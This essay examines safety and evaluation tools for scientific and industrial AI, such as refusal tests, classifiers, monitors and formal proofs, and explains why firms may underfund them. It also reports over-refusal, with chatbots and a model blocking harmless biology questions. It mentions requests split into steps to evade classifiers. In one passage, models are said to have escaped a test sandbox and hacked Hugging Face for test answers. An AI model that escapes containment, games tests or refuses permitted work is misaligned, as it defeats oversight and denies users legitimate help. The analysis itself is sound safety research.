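# Safety and evaluation tools for scientific and industrial AI: what is missing and who should pay

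## What are safety and evaluation tools for scientific and industrial AI?

Safety and evaluation tools for scientific and industrial AI are the tests, safeguards, monitors and methods of proof for finding or reducing the harm an AI system can do in a laboratory, factory or power grid. Scientists use AI to search the literature, design proteins and choose experiments. Plant operators use it to predict breakdowns and, in a few places, to move valves. A chatbot, a protein model and a valve controller have different inputs, outputs and ways of failing, so a safety tool built for one often does nothing for another. Somebody then has to build and pay for a separate tool, and the organisations that make these systems have very different budgets.

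### Three kinds of system

A general-purpose model learns mainly from text and code, and its maker sells it for many uses, including science. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. In a typical scientific use, a doctoral student whose cell cultures keep dying types in her protocol and asks the chatbot what she did wrong. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls software in this role an assistant, because a person directs it closely. He distinguishes it from an agentic system, or agent, which plans and carries out many steps by itself.

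A biological AI model learns directly from biological data such as protein or genome sequences. AlphaFold 2 and Evo 2 are two examples, neither of which can hold a conversation. AlphaFold 2, which many biologists know, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, a string of letters that stand for amino acids. Researchers can also look up predicted shapes in a database of more than 200 million proteins. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, writes new DNA. It learned from about nine trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). Other specialised scientific models forecast the weather or predict the properties of materials.

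AI also directs physical equipment. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the software uses the results to choose the next one. At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, an AI controller sets two valves on a distillation column, a vessel that separates butadiene from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Butadiene is a raw material for synthetic rubber, which is used in tyres, seals and hoses (Control Global, *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*). The equipment maker Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the controller after a field test of almost a year. The same algorithm now helps to run a Saudi gas plant (Control Global, *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents*, 2025).

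These systems are increasingly combined. Chan and colleagues describe a test in which an OpenAI model wrote scripts for a liquid-handling robot, which then assembled DNA with the expected sequence. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that an agent and a biological tool may together do things that neither shows when tested alone.

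### Three kinds of harm

Deliberate misuse requires a person who wants to do harm, but the model may have been designed for a harmless purpose. Chan and colleagues recount how researchers took a drug-discovery model, reversed its objective so that it selected for toxicity instead of against it, and generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours.

AI can cause harm without anyone intending it. A laboratory system told to maximise some property of a microbe could make something hazardous because its goal did not tell it to avoid hazards. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this concern comes from general work on AI safety and that no incident in a biological laboratory has yet confirmed it. In industry, a model can "drift", which means it becomes less accurate as the plant changes and the data stop resembling what it learned from. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration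 of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) identifies this risk. The US cybersecurity agency wrote the guidance with agencies from six other countries for owners of operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical equipment.

Wrong results cause harm when people rely on them. In a hypothetical example from CISA, a model predicts badly when a generator will fail, and the owner scraps good equipment early. Operators who rely on such a model may also lose the skill to run the machine without it. In science, errors can be harder to see. One protein model predicts that nearly every protein begins with the amino acid methionine, which is usually right. Researchers traced how the model reached this answer and found that it applies a learned pattern about first positions instead of detecting the amino acid itself, so it fails on proteins that begin with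 a different one.

The categories overlap, since a wrong reading that opens a valve can cause an accident. They are still worth separating because they need different defences. Stopping misuse requires judging a user's purpose. Preventing accidents means limiting what a machine can do, whoever is using it, and guarding against wrong results mostly means measuring accuracy on the cases that matter.

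### The main tools

| Tool | Against misuse | Against accident | Against wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation (a structured test) | Does the model hand over dangerous instructions? | Does the controller stay within limits in simulation? | How often is it right on unfamiliar cases? |
| Safeguard (a limit on use or action) | Refusals, filters, checks on users | Human sign-off before risky steps; physical interlocks | Rules that bar a model from safety decisions |
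| Runtime monitor (a watch on the working system) | Spots suspicious patterns of use | Hands control to a backup | Flags data unlike the training data |
| Formal verification (computer-checked proof) | Closes software flaws that an attacker could use | Proves that a modelled system stays within set limits | Proves that a calculation meets its specification |
| Downstream check (a test outside the AI) | Screening of DNA orders | Independent safety instruments | A repeat experiment or a second sensor |

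The term "evaluation" covers tests that measure quite different things. The Virology Capabilities Test measures what a model knows about laboratory troubleshooting. The leading model scored 43.8%, against 22.1% for virologists answering in their own areas. A randomised trial tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in the laboratory. Its 153 participants tried tasks that modelled parts of a virology workflow, and access to mid-2025 chatbots did not significantly improve their ability to complete them. Chan and colleagues, who review both studies, warn against treating a written test score as proof of what someone could do in a laboratory. The trial's result is also limited to models that are now more than a year old.

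Formal verification needs a mathematical model of the system, a specification of what the system must never do, and a certificate, which is a piece of mathematics that a computer can check. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British government research programme, gives the Lyapunov function as the standard example of a certificate. This is a quantity, rather like energy, that always falls as the system runs, so the system must settle down. Finding such a function can be very hard, but checking it is much easier. The proof covers only the model and the specification, so a plant with a valid proof can still be unsafe if, for example, its distillation column boils differently from the modelled one.

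For plants and vehicles, Ammann proposes a main controller, a runtime monitor that watches it, and a backup controller that takes over when needed, with a proof that covers the three together. In principle, an engineer could then use a neural network that nobody fully understands. Monitoring an agent is harder because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, the warning signs may be scattered across tool calls, code and data access, where a monitor made for single chat exchanges would miss them.

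Downstream checks have the advantage of not depending on the model's developer. In synthesis screening, for example, a company that makes DNA to order compares each order with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. It can do this no matter which model or person designed the sequence.

### Who makes the models

A few large companies make the leading general-purpose models. They mostly sell access through an app or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. Because the model stays on the company's computers, the company can filter answers, keep logs and cut a customer off. It can also offer managed access, which means giving a capability only to users it has checked, or only for approved purposes. OpenAI does this with a life-sciences model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* describes free access for vetted developers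 who work on early warning, diagnostics and vaccines, with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory among the first partners.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* counts 1,196 models, nearly all released since September 2024, and finds that universities produced the vast majority of those with public documentation. Companies are much more prominent among the 72 models that Epoch AI classes as notable, and little is publicly known about the models drug firms build for their own use. Many developers release open weights, meaning they publish the numbers the model learned in training so that anyone can run and alter it. Epoch AI puts the share at about 23%, while 58% publish the code to run the model and only 3.8% restrict users to an API.

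Chan and colleagues argue that once a model's weights are openly released, every safeguard they discuss becomes unenforceable, because monitoring, output screening and withdrawing access all require the developer to control the model. This is slightly too strong, since a developer can leave dangerous sequences out of the training data, and the released model will lack them until someone adds them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on data of their own choosing. But fine-tuning is routine in biology, and about one in five of the models in Epoch AI's count was built on someone else's model. Aharony (2026), in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, suggests that academics may resist closed models but may also adopt a culture of responsibility more readily.

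Industrial AI systems have no typical maker. Yokogawa developed the Yokkaichi algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, the plant's operator supplied data and know-how, and Japan's economy ministry subsidised the project behind the first trial. CISA says an owner can buy a finished AI system, build one in-house, or have a vendor adapt one. In effect, it tells owners to set out in writing what they, the AI's manufacturer, the equipment supplier and the integrator are each responsible for.

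These differences affect who would pay for a tool. A company that sells access to its model has income from its users and can turn on a new filter for all of them at once. A university group may have no income from its model and no control over downloaded copies. Giving the group a free filter would achieve little, because anyone who downloads the model can leave the filter out. Funding DNA screening might do more. A plant operator has a strong interest in preventing damage to its own plant, but a test tailored to one distillation column has few other buyers. Even organizations that could afford a tool may spend too little on it if most of the benefit goes to others.

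### One test, carried across three systems

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) is a refusal test for chatbots, built at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 prompts. A chatbot should decline 398 of them when an ordinary user asks, although 149 of those concern material that a verified researcher might properly see under managed access. It should answer the other 144, which cover harmless biology, including some topics close to those it should refuse. The team gave each prompt ten times to each of 52 models. Unless a model blocked the request outright, three language models voted on whether the reply contained what the user had asked for.

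Correct refusals ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also refused nearly a quarter of the questions it should have answered. When the team re-ran four models on 2 July 2026, weeks after the first run, the results for three had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points, so a test like this needs upkeep. Marshall and colleagues say that it measures access to information, not how much a reply would actually help.

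The test works less well when a chatbot's answer is a protein sequence. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 32 chatbots to design harmful proteins, then used software to predict whether each sequence was a plausible protein and whether it was toxic. Refusal rates had almost no correlation with the share of answers that the software flagged. GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of the requests and had 24.1% flagged, while DeepSeek-V3 refused none and had 24.4% flagged. However, the five models that refused more than 90% of requests all had flagged shares of 1.1% or below. These are software predictions, and nobody made the proteins. Still, the best chatbot tested as a judge caught only 17.5% of the flagged sequences, so reading the answers can't replace checking them with biological software.

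Making models refuse more also causes problems. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same protein-design prompts and measured strict refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. A needless refusal in a chat delays a researcher by a few minutes, but in an automated pipeline it stops the work.

The 542 prompts would not work on Evo 2, because it processes DNA sequences rather than English and has no way to refuse a request. Chan and colleagues explain that refusal training presupposes a model that represents a user's intent, which sequence models do not. A tester would need a different test, for instance giving the model part of a known dangerous sequence, checking whether it completes the sequence, and using prediction software or a laboratory to assess the result. If the weights are open, the tester should then fine-tune the model and repeat the test.

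The refusal test does not apply to the controller at Yokkaichi because it receives no requests. It takes in the state of the column and returns valve settings. If it returned nothing, the valves would stay where they were while the column kept boiling, which is not obviously safe. A useful evaluation would check whether the liquid stays within 5% of its target level when the weather changes, and what happens if it does not.

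Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how the companies introduced the AI in stages. The AI first learned on a simulator of the plant. Operators then entered its suggestions into the ordinary control system by hand. Finally, it controlled the valves directly for 35 days in early 2022, with separate safety instruments and the old control system standing ready. During that time, nervous operators rang a manager to ask whether they could switch it off. Plant staff now put the controller's reliability at "100%", but that figure comes from a customer story on the seller's website. Functional safety, the engineering discipline for such systems, would require a proven limit on dangerous failures, which a good record on one column does not provide.

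Counting both missed dangers and false alarms, as the chatbot test does, also makes sense for industrial AI. A plant monitor that raises false alarms causes shutdowns and distracts operators, much as an over-cautious chatbot blocks honest research. The chatbot test's prompts, judges and scores can't be reused. SecureBio could build its test with fifteen specialists and ordinary access to the models. An equivalent test for the column needs a simulator of that particular plant, which few people outside Yokogawa and the plant's owner could make.

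## Why might commercial providers spend too little on these tools?

In 1959 the American economist Richard Nelson asked why companies do less basic research than society would want. He argued that a company pays the full cost of a project, but the findings mostly help other people with later work, often in industries where the company sells nothing, so it turns down some projects that would have been worth the money to society. He expected companies with many kinds of product to do more basic research, because an unexpected finding was more likely to fit something they made.

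Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons why companies spend too little on research. Research is risky, and nobody will insure a company against failing at it, since the policy would remove much of the reason to succeed. The company can keep only part of the value of what it finds. Finally, a finding costs almost nothing to share with more users. Everyone can use it only if it is free, but then no company has a reason to do the research. A patent or a trade secret lets the company charge, but then some people who could have used the finding go without.

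Arrow gives the example of elaborate tests showing that a metal resists high heat. Everyone who picks the metal for that reason uses the result, and so does a rival who goes on to test similar metals. All of them would have to pay for the tester to be fully rewarded, but no workable patent law could track what they owe. Similarly, if a company works out how to test whether a protein model will complete a dangerous sequence, its rivals can read the method and run it on their own models for the price of the computing time. Selling the method privately is also difficult, because a buyer can't judge what information is worth before seeing it, and has no need to buy it afterwards.

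Nelson and Arrow thought the problem was worst for basic research, and many safety tools aren't basic research. A simulator of one distillation column is ordinary engineering, and most of its benefit stays with the plant's owner. But applied research and product development also create knowledge that others use for less than it is worth, as an analysis for NIST, the US standards institute, points out. On AI, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes its strongest case about exploratory safety research, suggesting that spillovers and large upfront costs lead to too little of it. This is an inference from how research markets usually behave, not from a measured shortfall.

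Nelson later objected to part of this reasoning. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he stood by most of his original paper but no longer liked to explain universities and public laboratories as responses to market failure. He wrote that showing that companies do a job badly is at best an incomplete explanation of why another institution does it.

### When rivals share the benefit

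Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and if people who don't pay are hard to exclude. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a report on American support for computing research, adds that private firms, as well as governments, can supply such goods. It gives technical standards as an example. Every manufacturer gains from an agreed thread size for nuts and bolts, but developing the standard and giving it away may not be profitable for any one of them.

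*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) applies the idea of a public good to AI safety as a whole, which is too broad for deciding who would pay for which tool. A published test method is close to a pure public good, but a filter on a company's own servers is not, because the company decides whose requests pass through it. A secret set of test questions is in between. Many developers can use the same questions, but if the questions leak into their training data, the scores stop meaning much. The owner therefore has to restrict access, and would have to do so anyway for questions about dangerous biology.

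Firms can fail to build a tool that is worth more to them collectively than it costs, because they have no agreement to share the cost. This is a coordination failure. Suppose a tool costs £6m to build and five firms would each gain £2m from it. No firm would build it alone, because it would lose £4m. But the five would gain £10m between them, so if each put £1.2m into a pooled fund, each would end up £0.8m ahead.

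That agreement may be hard to get. If four firms go ahead without the fifth, they pay £1.5m each and still gain, while the fifth gets its £2m without paying. Each firm would therefore prefer to hold out, and if two or three do, the fund collapses. One remedy is a contract under which nobody pays unless everybody signs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests another, a law requiring AI firms to insure themselves through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. Such a law would in effect push the firms into a joint venture on safety research.

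Benefits can also leak to a company's customers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, for instance travel agencies that want a chatbot. The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety training, and then bargains with each firm over the fee for using the model. Each firm can add safety training of its own before they all compete for consumers. A firm's cost per unit of output is

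a + b / N^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b sets how expensive imperfect training is, N is the effective amount of safety data, and β describes how quickly more data helps. The supplier's data raises N for every firm, whereas a firm's own data raises it only for that firm.

In this model, the supplier may spend less on safety than would be best for the industry's profits or for the wider market. Its spending makes the product safer for every customer, but it has to spend the money before bargaining over fees, and the fees cover only part of the gain. The competing firms generally spend more than would maximise their joint profit, which makes sense if a safer firm takes some of its sales from rivals. If science works the same way, a drug company will pay to test an AI system on its own chemistry, but testing that would help every drug company will be neglected. However,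 Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophes.

### When the harm falls on outsiders

In a second version of the example, the tool still costs £6m, but each of the five firms gains only £1m, while the public gains £30m because accidents become less likely. No firm builds the tool alone, and this time the pool fails too, because the firms would be paying £6m for £5m of benefit. The tool is still worth building for society as a whole, because the total benefit is £35m.

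This is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction. The first version technically had one too, since any firm that built the tool would have helped the other four, but those five firms could have reached an agreement in one meeting. Here most of the people who benefit are members of the public, who will never sign a contract with a software company and may never learn that the tool protected them.

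The two problems need different remedies. Someone can fix a coordination failure by bringing the firms together, drafting the contract and perhaps reassuring them that competition law allows it. The government could also pay for the tool, but that would spend public money on something the firms could have bought themselves. Fixing an externality requires outside money or a law that makes the firms responsible for the harm. In the second example, a little over £1m of outside money would be enough if the firms had already agreed to pool their £5m. Without the pool, a funder would have to provide more than £5m to persuade a single firm to build the tool.

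Harm to outsiders matters more for some systems than for others. An explosion at a chemical plant usually hurts the plant's owner first. A power cut costs a utility some sales, but it can cost the utility's customers far more. A pathogen can spread to people in countries where nobody has used the model that helped to make it. Testing a model can also harm outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to look for the test answers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) uses the episode in *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* to argue that companies neglect research on reliable AI, and is asking Congress to fund such research.

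The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace. Much of the possible harm in science fits that description. If a protein model gives slightly wrong answers, hundreds of laboratories may lose a few weeks each, and most will never find out why.

### When a firm can do more damage than it can pay for

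Liability law can make a firm pay for some of the harm it causes others. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that this gives the firm less incentive to prevent harm when it can't pay in full. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that leads to $100,000 of liability the same as one that leads to $30,000, because either way they lose everything. Shavell also gives the example of an electric utility with $100m of assets that is considering building a nuclear power plant. An accident could cause billions in losses, but because the utility can lose only its $100m, it may spend too little on safety, and it may build a plant that it shouldn't build.

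In simplified form, suppose a firm spends x on precautions, an accident then has probability p(x), and the loss would be L. Society wants the firm to choose the x that makes

x + p(x)L

as small as possible. But a firm with assets y, where y is less than L, can lose no more than y. If it cares only about its average outcome, it minimises

x + p(x)y

instead. Each pound of precaution now saves it less, so it buys less precaution. Shavell proves that a firm with few enough assets takes no care at all.

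As a second example, suppose an AI system has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a £50bn accident, which is an expected loss of £50m a year. A safety tool that costs £6m a year and halves that chance would save society an expected £25m a year, so it is worth buying. But a firm worth £10bn can lose at most £10bn, so its own expected loss is £10m a year. The tool would save the firm an expected £5m a year, which is £1m less than it costs.

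On these figures the tool pays for itself only if the firm is worth more than £12bn. For a start-up worth £20m, it would save only £10,000 a year. The cap matters much less for the largest AI companies, which are worth far more than the £50bn in the example. But even these companies might not pay victims in full, because their share price could collapse after a disaster, or they may have put the risky work into a subsidiary that owns very little.

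A large company may also expect to escape blame. If courts would trace the accident to its model only one time in five, the tool would save the company £5m a year in expected damages, even with no cap, so it too would decline to buy. With these numbers, the chance of being held responsible must exceed 24% for the purchase to make sense.

The legal standard changes the result. The calculation so far assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took proper care pays nothing. If a court would count the tool as proper care, the £10bn firm can spend £6m a year and owe nothing, or go without and face an expected bill of £10m, so it buys the tool. Shavell found more generally that negligence gives firms with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does. But the court has to know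 that the tool exists, and it may be hard to call a firm negligent for lacking something that nobody has built.

### Small markets and scarce experts

Safety tools for science and industry often cost a lot to develop and very little to copy, so the price needed to recover the development cost depends on the number of buyers. Recovering £6m would take £20,000 from each of 300 buyers, or £2m from each of three. The National Research Council describes a similar problem in the drug industry, where companies spend billions in pursuit of the next blockbuster while little money may go to less commercially valuable products.

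Commercial providers may spend too little on a tool that is worth more than it costs if they can't collect enough of that value. A small market alone doesn't prove this has happened. If a £6m tool would be worth £4m to its few buyers and nothing to anybody else, nobody should build it. But suppose it would be worth £2.5m to each of two large plants and £250,000 to each of ten small ones, or £7.5m in all. The seller could take £5m from two sales at £2.5m each or £3m from twelve sales at £250,000 each, so neither price would cover the £6m. Charging by plant size would solve this if the seller could find out what each owner would pay.

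Some of the cost is hard to reduce because few people can do the work. A chatbot test like SecureBio's needs biology specialists. A test for a laboratory robot needs people who understand the robot, the chemistry and the AI system, and most of them already have jobs. At first, more funding may only move them between employers or raise their pay.

Secrecy further limits which companies can build these tools. Governments classify some of what they know about biological weapons and weak points in power grids, so a company willing to test for a danger may be unable to learn exactly what to look for. Plant owners also withhold information, including the operating data that a realistic simulator would need. Without access to such information, a firm may build a tool that looks convincing but checks the wrong things.

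### Competition on speed

A developer that delays a model for testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. The National Research Council calls the general pattern "racing behaviour". A firm can gain a great deal by launching six months before a competitor, but consumers gain much less from having the product six months sooner. Firms in a race organise their research for speed, even when a slower programme would cost less.

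*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most kinds of mental work. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed. The paper is about civilisation-scale disaster, so the result does not transfer directly to a test for protein models. But a company racing to release a general-purpose model will probably find it hard to spare its best engineers, or several weeks before a launch, for a specialist test that few customers have asked for.

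The pressure is much weaker where buyers are cautious. The owner of the Yokkaichi plant adopted its AI controller only after a long field test, and a supplier would probably not have won the contract by offering to skip it. In Tsoy's model, competition also makes firms spend more on safety, because they pay for their own accidents. So competition seems to favour safety when a failure costs the firm or its customers money, and to work against it when others bear the cost.

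### The American government's diagnosis

DARPA's *AI Forge* report, which the US defence research agency released with the National Science Foundation in June 2026, sets out fifteen research problems in understanding AI systems, controlling them and protecting them from attack. According to the report, these problems "lack immediate commercial payoff", so private industry concentrates on other things and leaves them "underfunded and under-explored".

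The report is about national security, but some of it applies directly to science. One of the fifteen problems is how to evaluate AI that makes discoveries in fields such as chemistry, biology and materials science, when the system's findings may go beyond what its examiners know and the right answer may not be clear for years. Another is how to build sandboxes, sealed environments that limit what an AI agent can reach, and the report gives automated scientific discovery as a critical use for them. The report covers industry less directly, but three of the military needs on the agencies' list also arise in places such as refineries. These are fitting AI into old infrastructure, meeting strict certification standards and handling actions too fast for people to supervise.

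The explanation for underspending on military AI tools applies less well to scientific and industrial AI than the list of problems does. Military AI has few buyers, and a supplier may be unable to sell the results of secret work to anyone else. Drug companies, chemical producers and utilities are private customers with budgets, and some will pay for a tool that prevents a ruined batch or a shutdown. Providers in both fields still neglect research that helps everyone a little but no single buyer enough to pay for it, as well as protection for people who are not customers.

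The statement is limited evidence because it comes from agencies that were launching a programme to fund this research, and it includes no figures on what companies spend. Eight leading AI companies attended the workshop that agreed on the research problems, but a company can agree that a problem matters without admitting that it has neglected it. The agencies also hope to reduce the risk enough for companies to invest later, so they do not regard the lack of payoff as permanent.

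In DARPA's announcement of the programme, its manager, Matthew Marge, gives another reason for the gap. He says companies have the enormous models and computers, while universities do the deep research, so work that needs both is hard to do in either place alone. The same is true in biology, where few companies employ virologists and most virologists don't have access to companies' unreleased models.

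### Reasons a firm might spend enough

Companies may still spend something on these tools. But the economists' claim, as the National Research Council explains, is about whether there will be enough research, not whether there will be any. Companies pay for some open-ended research to follow a field and pick up ideas from other people's work. AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, a summary of work by the economist Nathan Rosenberg, adds that research can show a buyer such as a government that the company is competent. A published safety test could serve both purposes.

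Reputation gives firms a more direct reason to spend on these tools, at least to prevent failures that people notice. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, expects companies to deal with chatbots that serve customers badly and self-driving cars that crash, because these hurt sales or lead to lawsuits. He is less hopeful about costly research into what models might unexpectedly be able to do, and about failures that arise when many AI agents interact, where nobody may know whom to blame. A company would get terrible publicity if its chatbot helped to design a toxic molecule, but probably none if its protein model was wrong about an obscure enzyme.

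Customers can also demand proof of safety. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, expects companies and governments to be more cautious buyers than consumers, who often can't tell how safe a product is and don't bear all the risk. Most industrial AI goes to these more cautious buyers. A utility, for example, can refuse to sign a contract until the supplier has shown what happens when a sensor fails. But a biologist who downloads a free protein model has no contract, little bargaining power, and no particular reason to ask whether the model would help someone else make a toxin.

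Regulation can make every competitor pay for a tool, so that buying it puts no firm at a disadvantage. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms may sometimes support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level raises investment, but a strict one cuts profits and might slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. That would be a real risk for a specialist tool with three customers.

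Insurance could make up for the cap on liability, but few capped firms would buy enough of it voluntarily. In the earlier example, full cover for the £50bn accident would cost at least £50m a year, and £40m of that would insure losses that the £10bn firm would never have had to pay. If the law required full cover, and the insurer could see that the firm was using the safety tool, the premium would fall to about £25m, saving the firm more than the £6m it spent on the tool. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that compulsory cover weakens the incentive to reduce risk when insurers can't observe how careful a firm is. A firm with full cover and a fixed premium would save nothing by buying the tool, so it would have less reason to buy it than an uninsured firm with £10bn of its own at risk.

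## What do general-purpose model companies already pay for in science?

Companies that sell general-purpose models put visible effort into preventing biological weapons, and sometimes turn away customers to do so. When Anthropic, the maker of Claude, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost every question about biology, including harmless ones. If companies neglected harm to outsiders, we would expect them to neglect biological weapons most of all, since a pandemic would mostly strike people who had never paid for a chatbot.

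### Safeguards from training to sale

A developer can start by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio, the non-profit behind the BioTIER refusal test, supplied lists of dangerous topics that were used in designing several leading models. The Frontier Model Forum warns in its list of safeguards against biological misuse that much of what an attacker needs to know also helps people make vaccines, and that a model can sometimes work out what was left out.

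Some developers have not yet built filters tailored to particular harms. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company removed personal data and sexual content from the training text of Beam, its first open-weight model. The company leaves such filters for future models.

In refusal training, the developer shows a model which requests to decline and which to answer, then rewards it for telling them apart. Improving one behavior tends to worsen the other. At one stage of Beam's safety training, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% while answers to harmless ones fell by 10.5%. A later stage reversed most of the fall in answers, but also about half of the rise in refusals. These figures cover every kind of harm, from weapons to fraud. The Forum says that refusal training also leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, where a clever prompt or some fine-tuning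 can bring it out.

Companies therefore add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a model with weaker biology skills, Opus 5, answers instead. Anthropic trains the classifier on written rules about what to allow. It spent several weeks rewriting those rules with expert advice and retraining the classifier. In August it announced that switches to the weaker model had fallen by about 85% in its own tests.

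Someone can get past a classifier by splitting a dangerous request into innocent-looking steps, so companies also watch how accounts behave over time. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic blocked them, and Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that no law required it to.

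Before release, each company judges how dangerous a model would be without these protections. It usually publishes the result in a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic uses two thresholds for help with making chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, at CB-1 and below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no protections. Anthropic put Opus 5 in the same category a month later.

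OpenAI rates GPT-5.5 as "High" for biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind places Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level but adds precautions anyway, according to Marshall and colleagues' survey of company practice. The companies set these thresholds themselves and decide whether a model has crossed them. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of Anthropic's tests, found that the company had run both human and automated evaluations on that model. But as far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from a model released in May.

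Managed access lets a company sell to some of the scientists its filters would block. The Forum's list describes identity checks on users as experimental or proposed, but Anthropic now loosens biology safeguards for professionals through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

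Companies also have selfish reasons to pay for all this. A government can take a product off the market, which gives its maker a reason to prevent harm to outsiders even if no victim ever sues. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* describes how officials came to worry that users could get round Fable's safeguards. The US Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide until the department lifted the restrictions. The episode followed a scare about AI hacking, but a failure in biology could presumably do a company just as much harm.

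### The Virology Capabilities Test

Companies use SecureBio's tests to measure their models' knowledge of biology. SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists the VCT among the three public biology tests that appear most often in companies' assessments. Its troubleshooting questions are meant to have answers that are hard to find online. They exclude explicitly hazardous material, so a good score means a model could help with legitimate virology as well as misuse.

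Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model has to select all the correct ones and no others. It gets no credit for a partly correct selection. This makes scores look low. Suppose a model judges each statement correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent. It will then get a question with k statements right with probability

p^k

On a question with six statements, someone who judges 78% of statements correctly would score about 22%, roughly what expert virologists score in their own specialities. A model that judges 90% correctly would score 53%. Random guessing would score about 6% on the shortest questions and almost nothing on the longest.

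Recent models score in the fifties. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports a score of about 54% for OpenAI's model with its biology filters switched off. Reflection AI ran 13 open-weight models on the 107 questions in the July 2026 version that need no images. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored highest at 56.4%, Beam scored 52%, and human experts averaged 21.1%. The two evaluations may have used different questions, so these scores don't establish that GLM-5.2 beats GPT-5.6 Sol. But anyone can now download a model that scores more than twice as high as the expert average on this test, though the test doesn't measure whether using the model makes people more successful in a laboratory.

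SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index combines the VCT with several other SecureBio tests, including tests of whether an AI agent can write code for laboratory robots. SecureBio calculates it in the same way as the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimating the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together so that models that took different tests can be compared on one scale. The index has risen clearly over successive generations of models, but some newer models score below older ones from the same family because they refuse some questions and a refusal counts as a failure. A newer model's lower score can therefore reflect better safeguards, even if the model knows more biology than its predecessor.

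Several organisations pay for this work. Mueller and Donoughe, who run SecureBio and its AI team, report that the organisation licenses tests to several leading developers and assesses models for them before release. It also has a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, and American and European government contracts. The companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, says in *Latest from the FMF* that it supported the VCT through its AI Safety Fund. This resembles the pooled fund in the earlier example of five firms, and suggests that rivals can share the cost of a test they all need. But SecureBio has also needed money from philanthropists and governments, so its tests are weak evidence that the companies would have paid for everything themselves.

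### Why BioTIER asks harmless questions

BioTIER includes harmless questions because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of dangerous requests. Of the 24 themes the harmless questions cover, 10 are close to the dangerous material. For example, a student might ask in general terms what a biological weapon is. The scores therefore exaggerate how often a cautious model refuses everyday questions.

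SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. The table combines results from SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the original study by Marshall and colleagues.

| Model | Tested | Risky requests refused | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October 2026 | about 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 November 2026 | about 99% | 56.7% |
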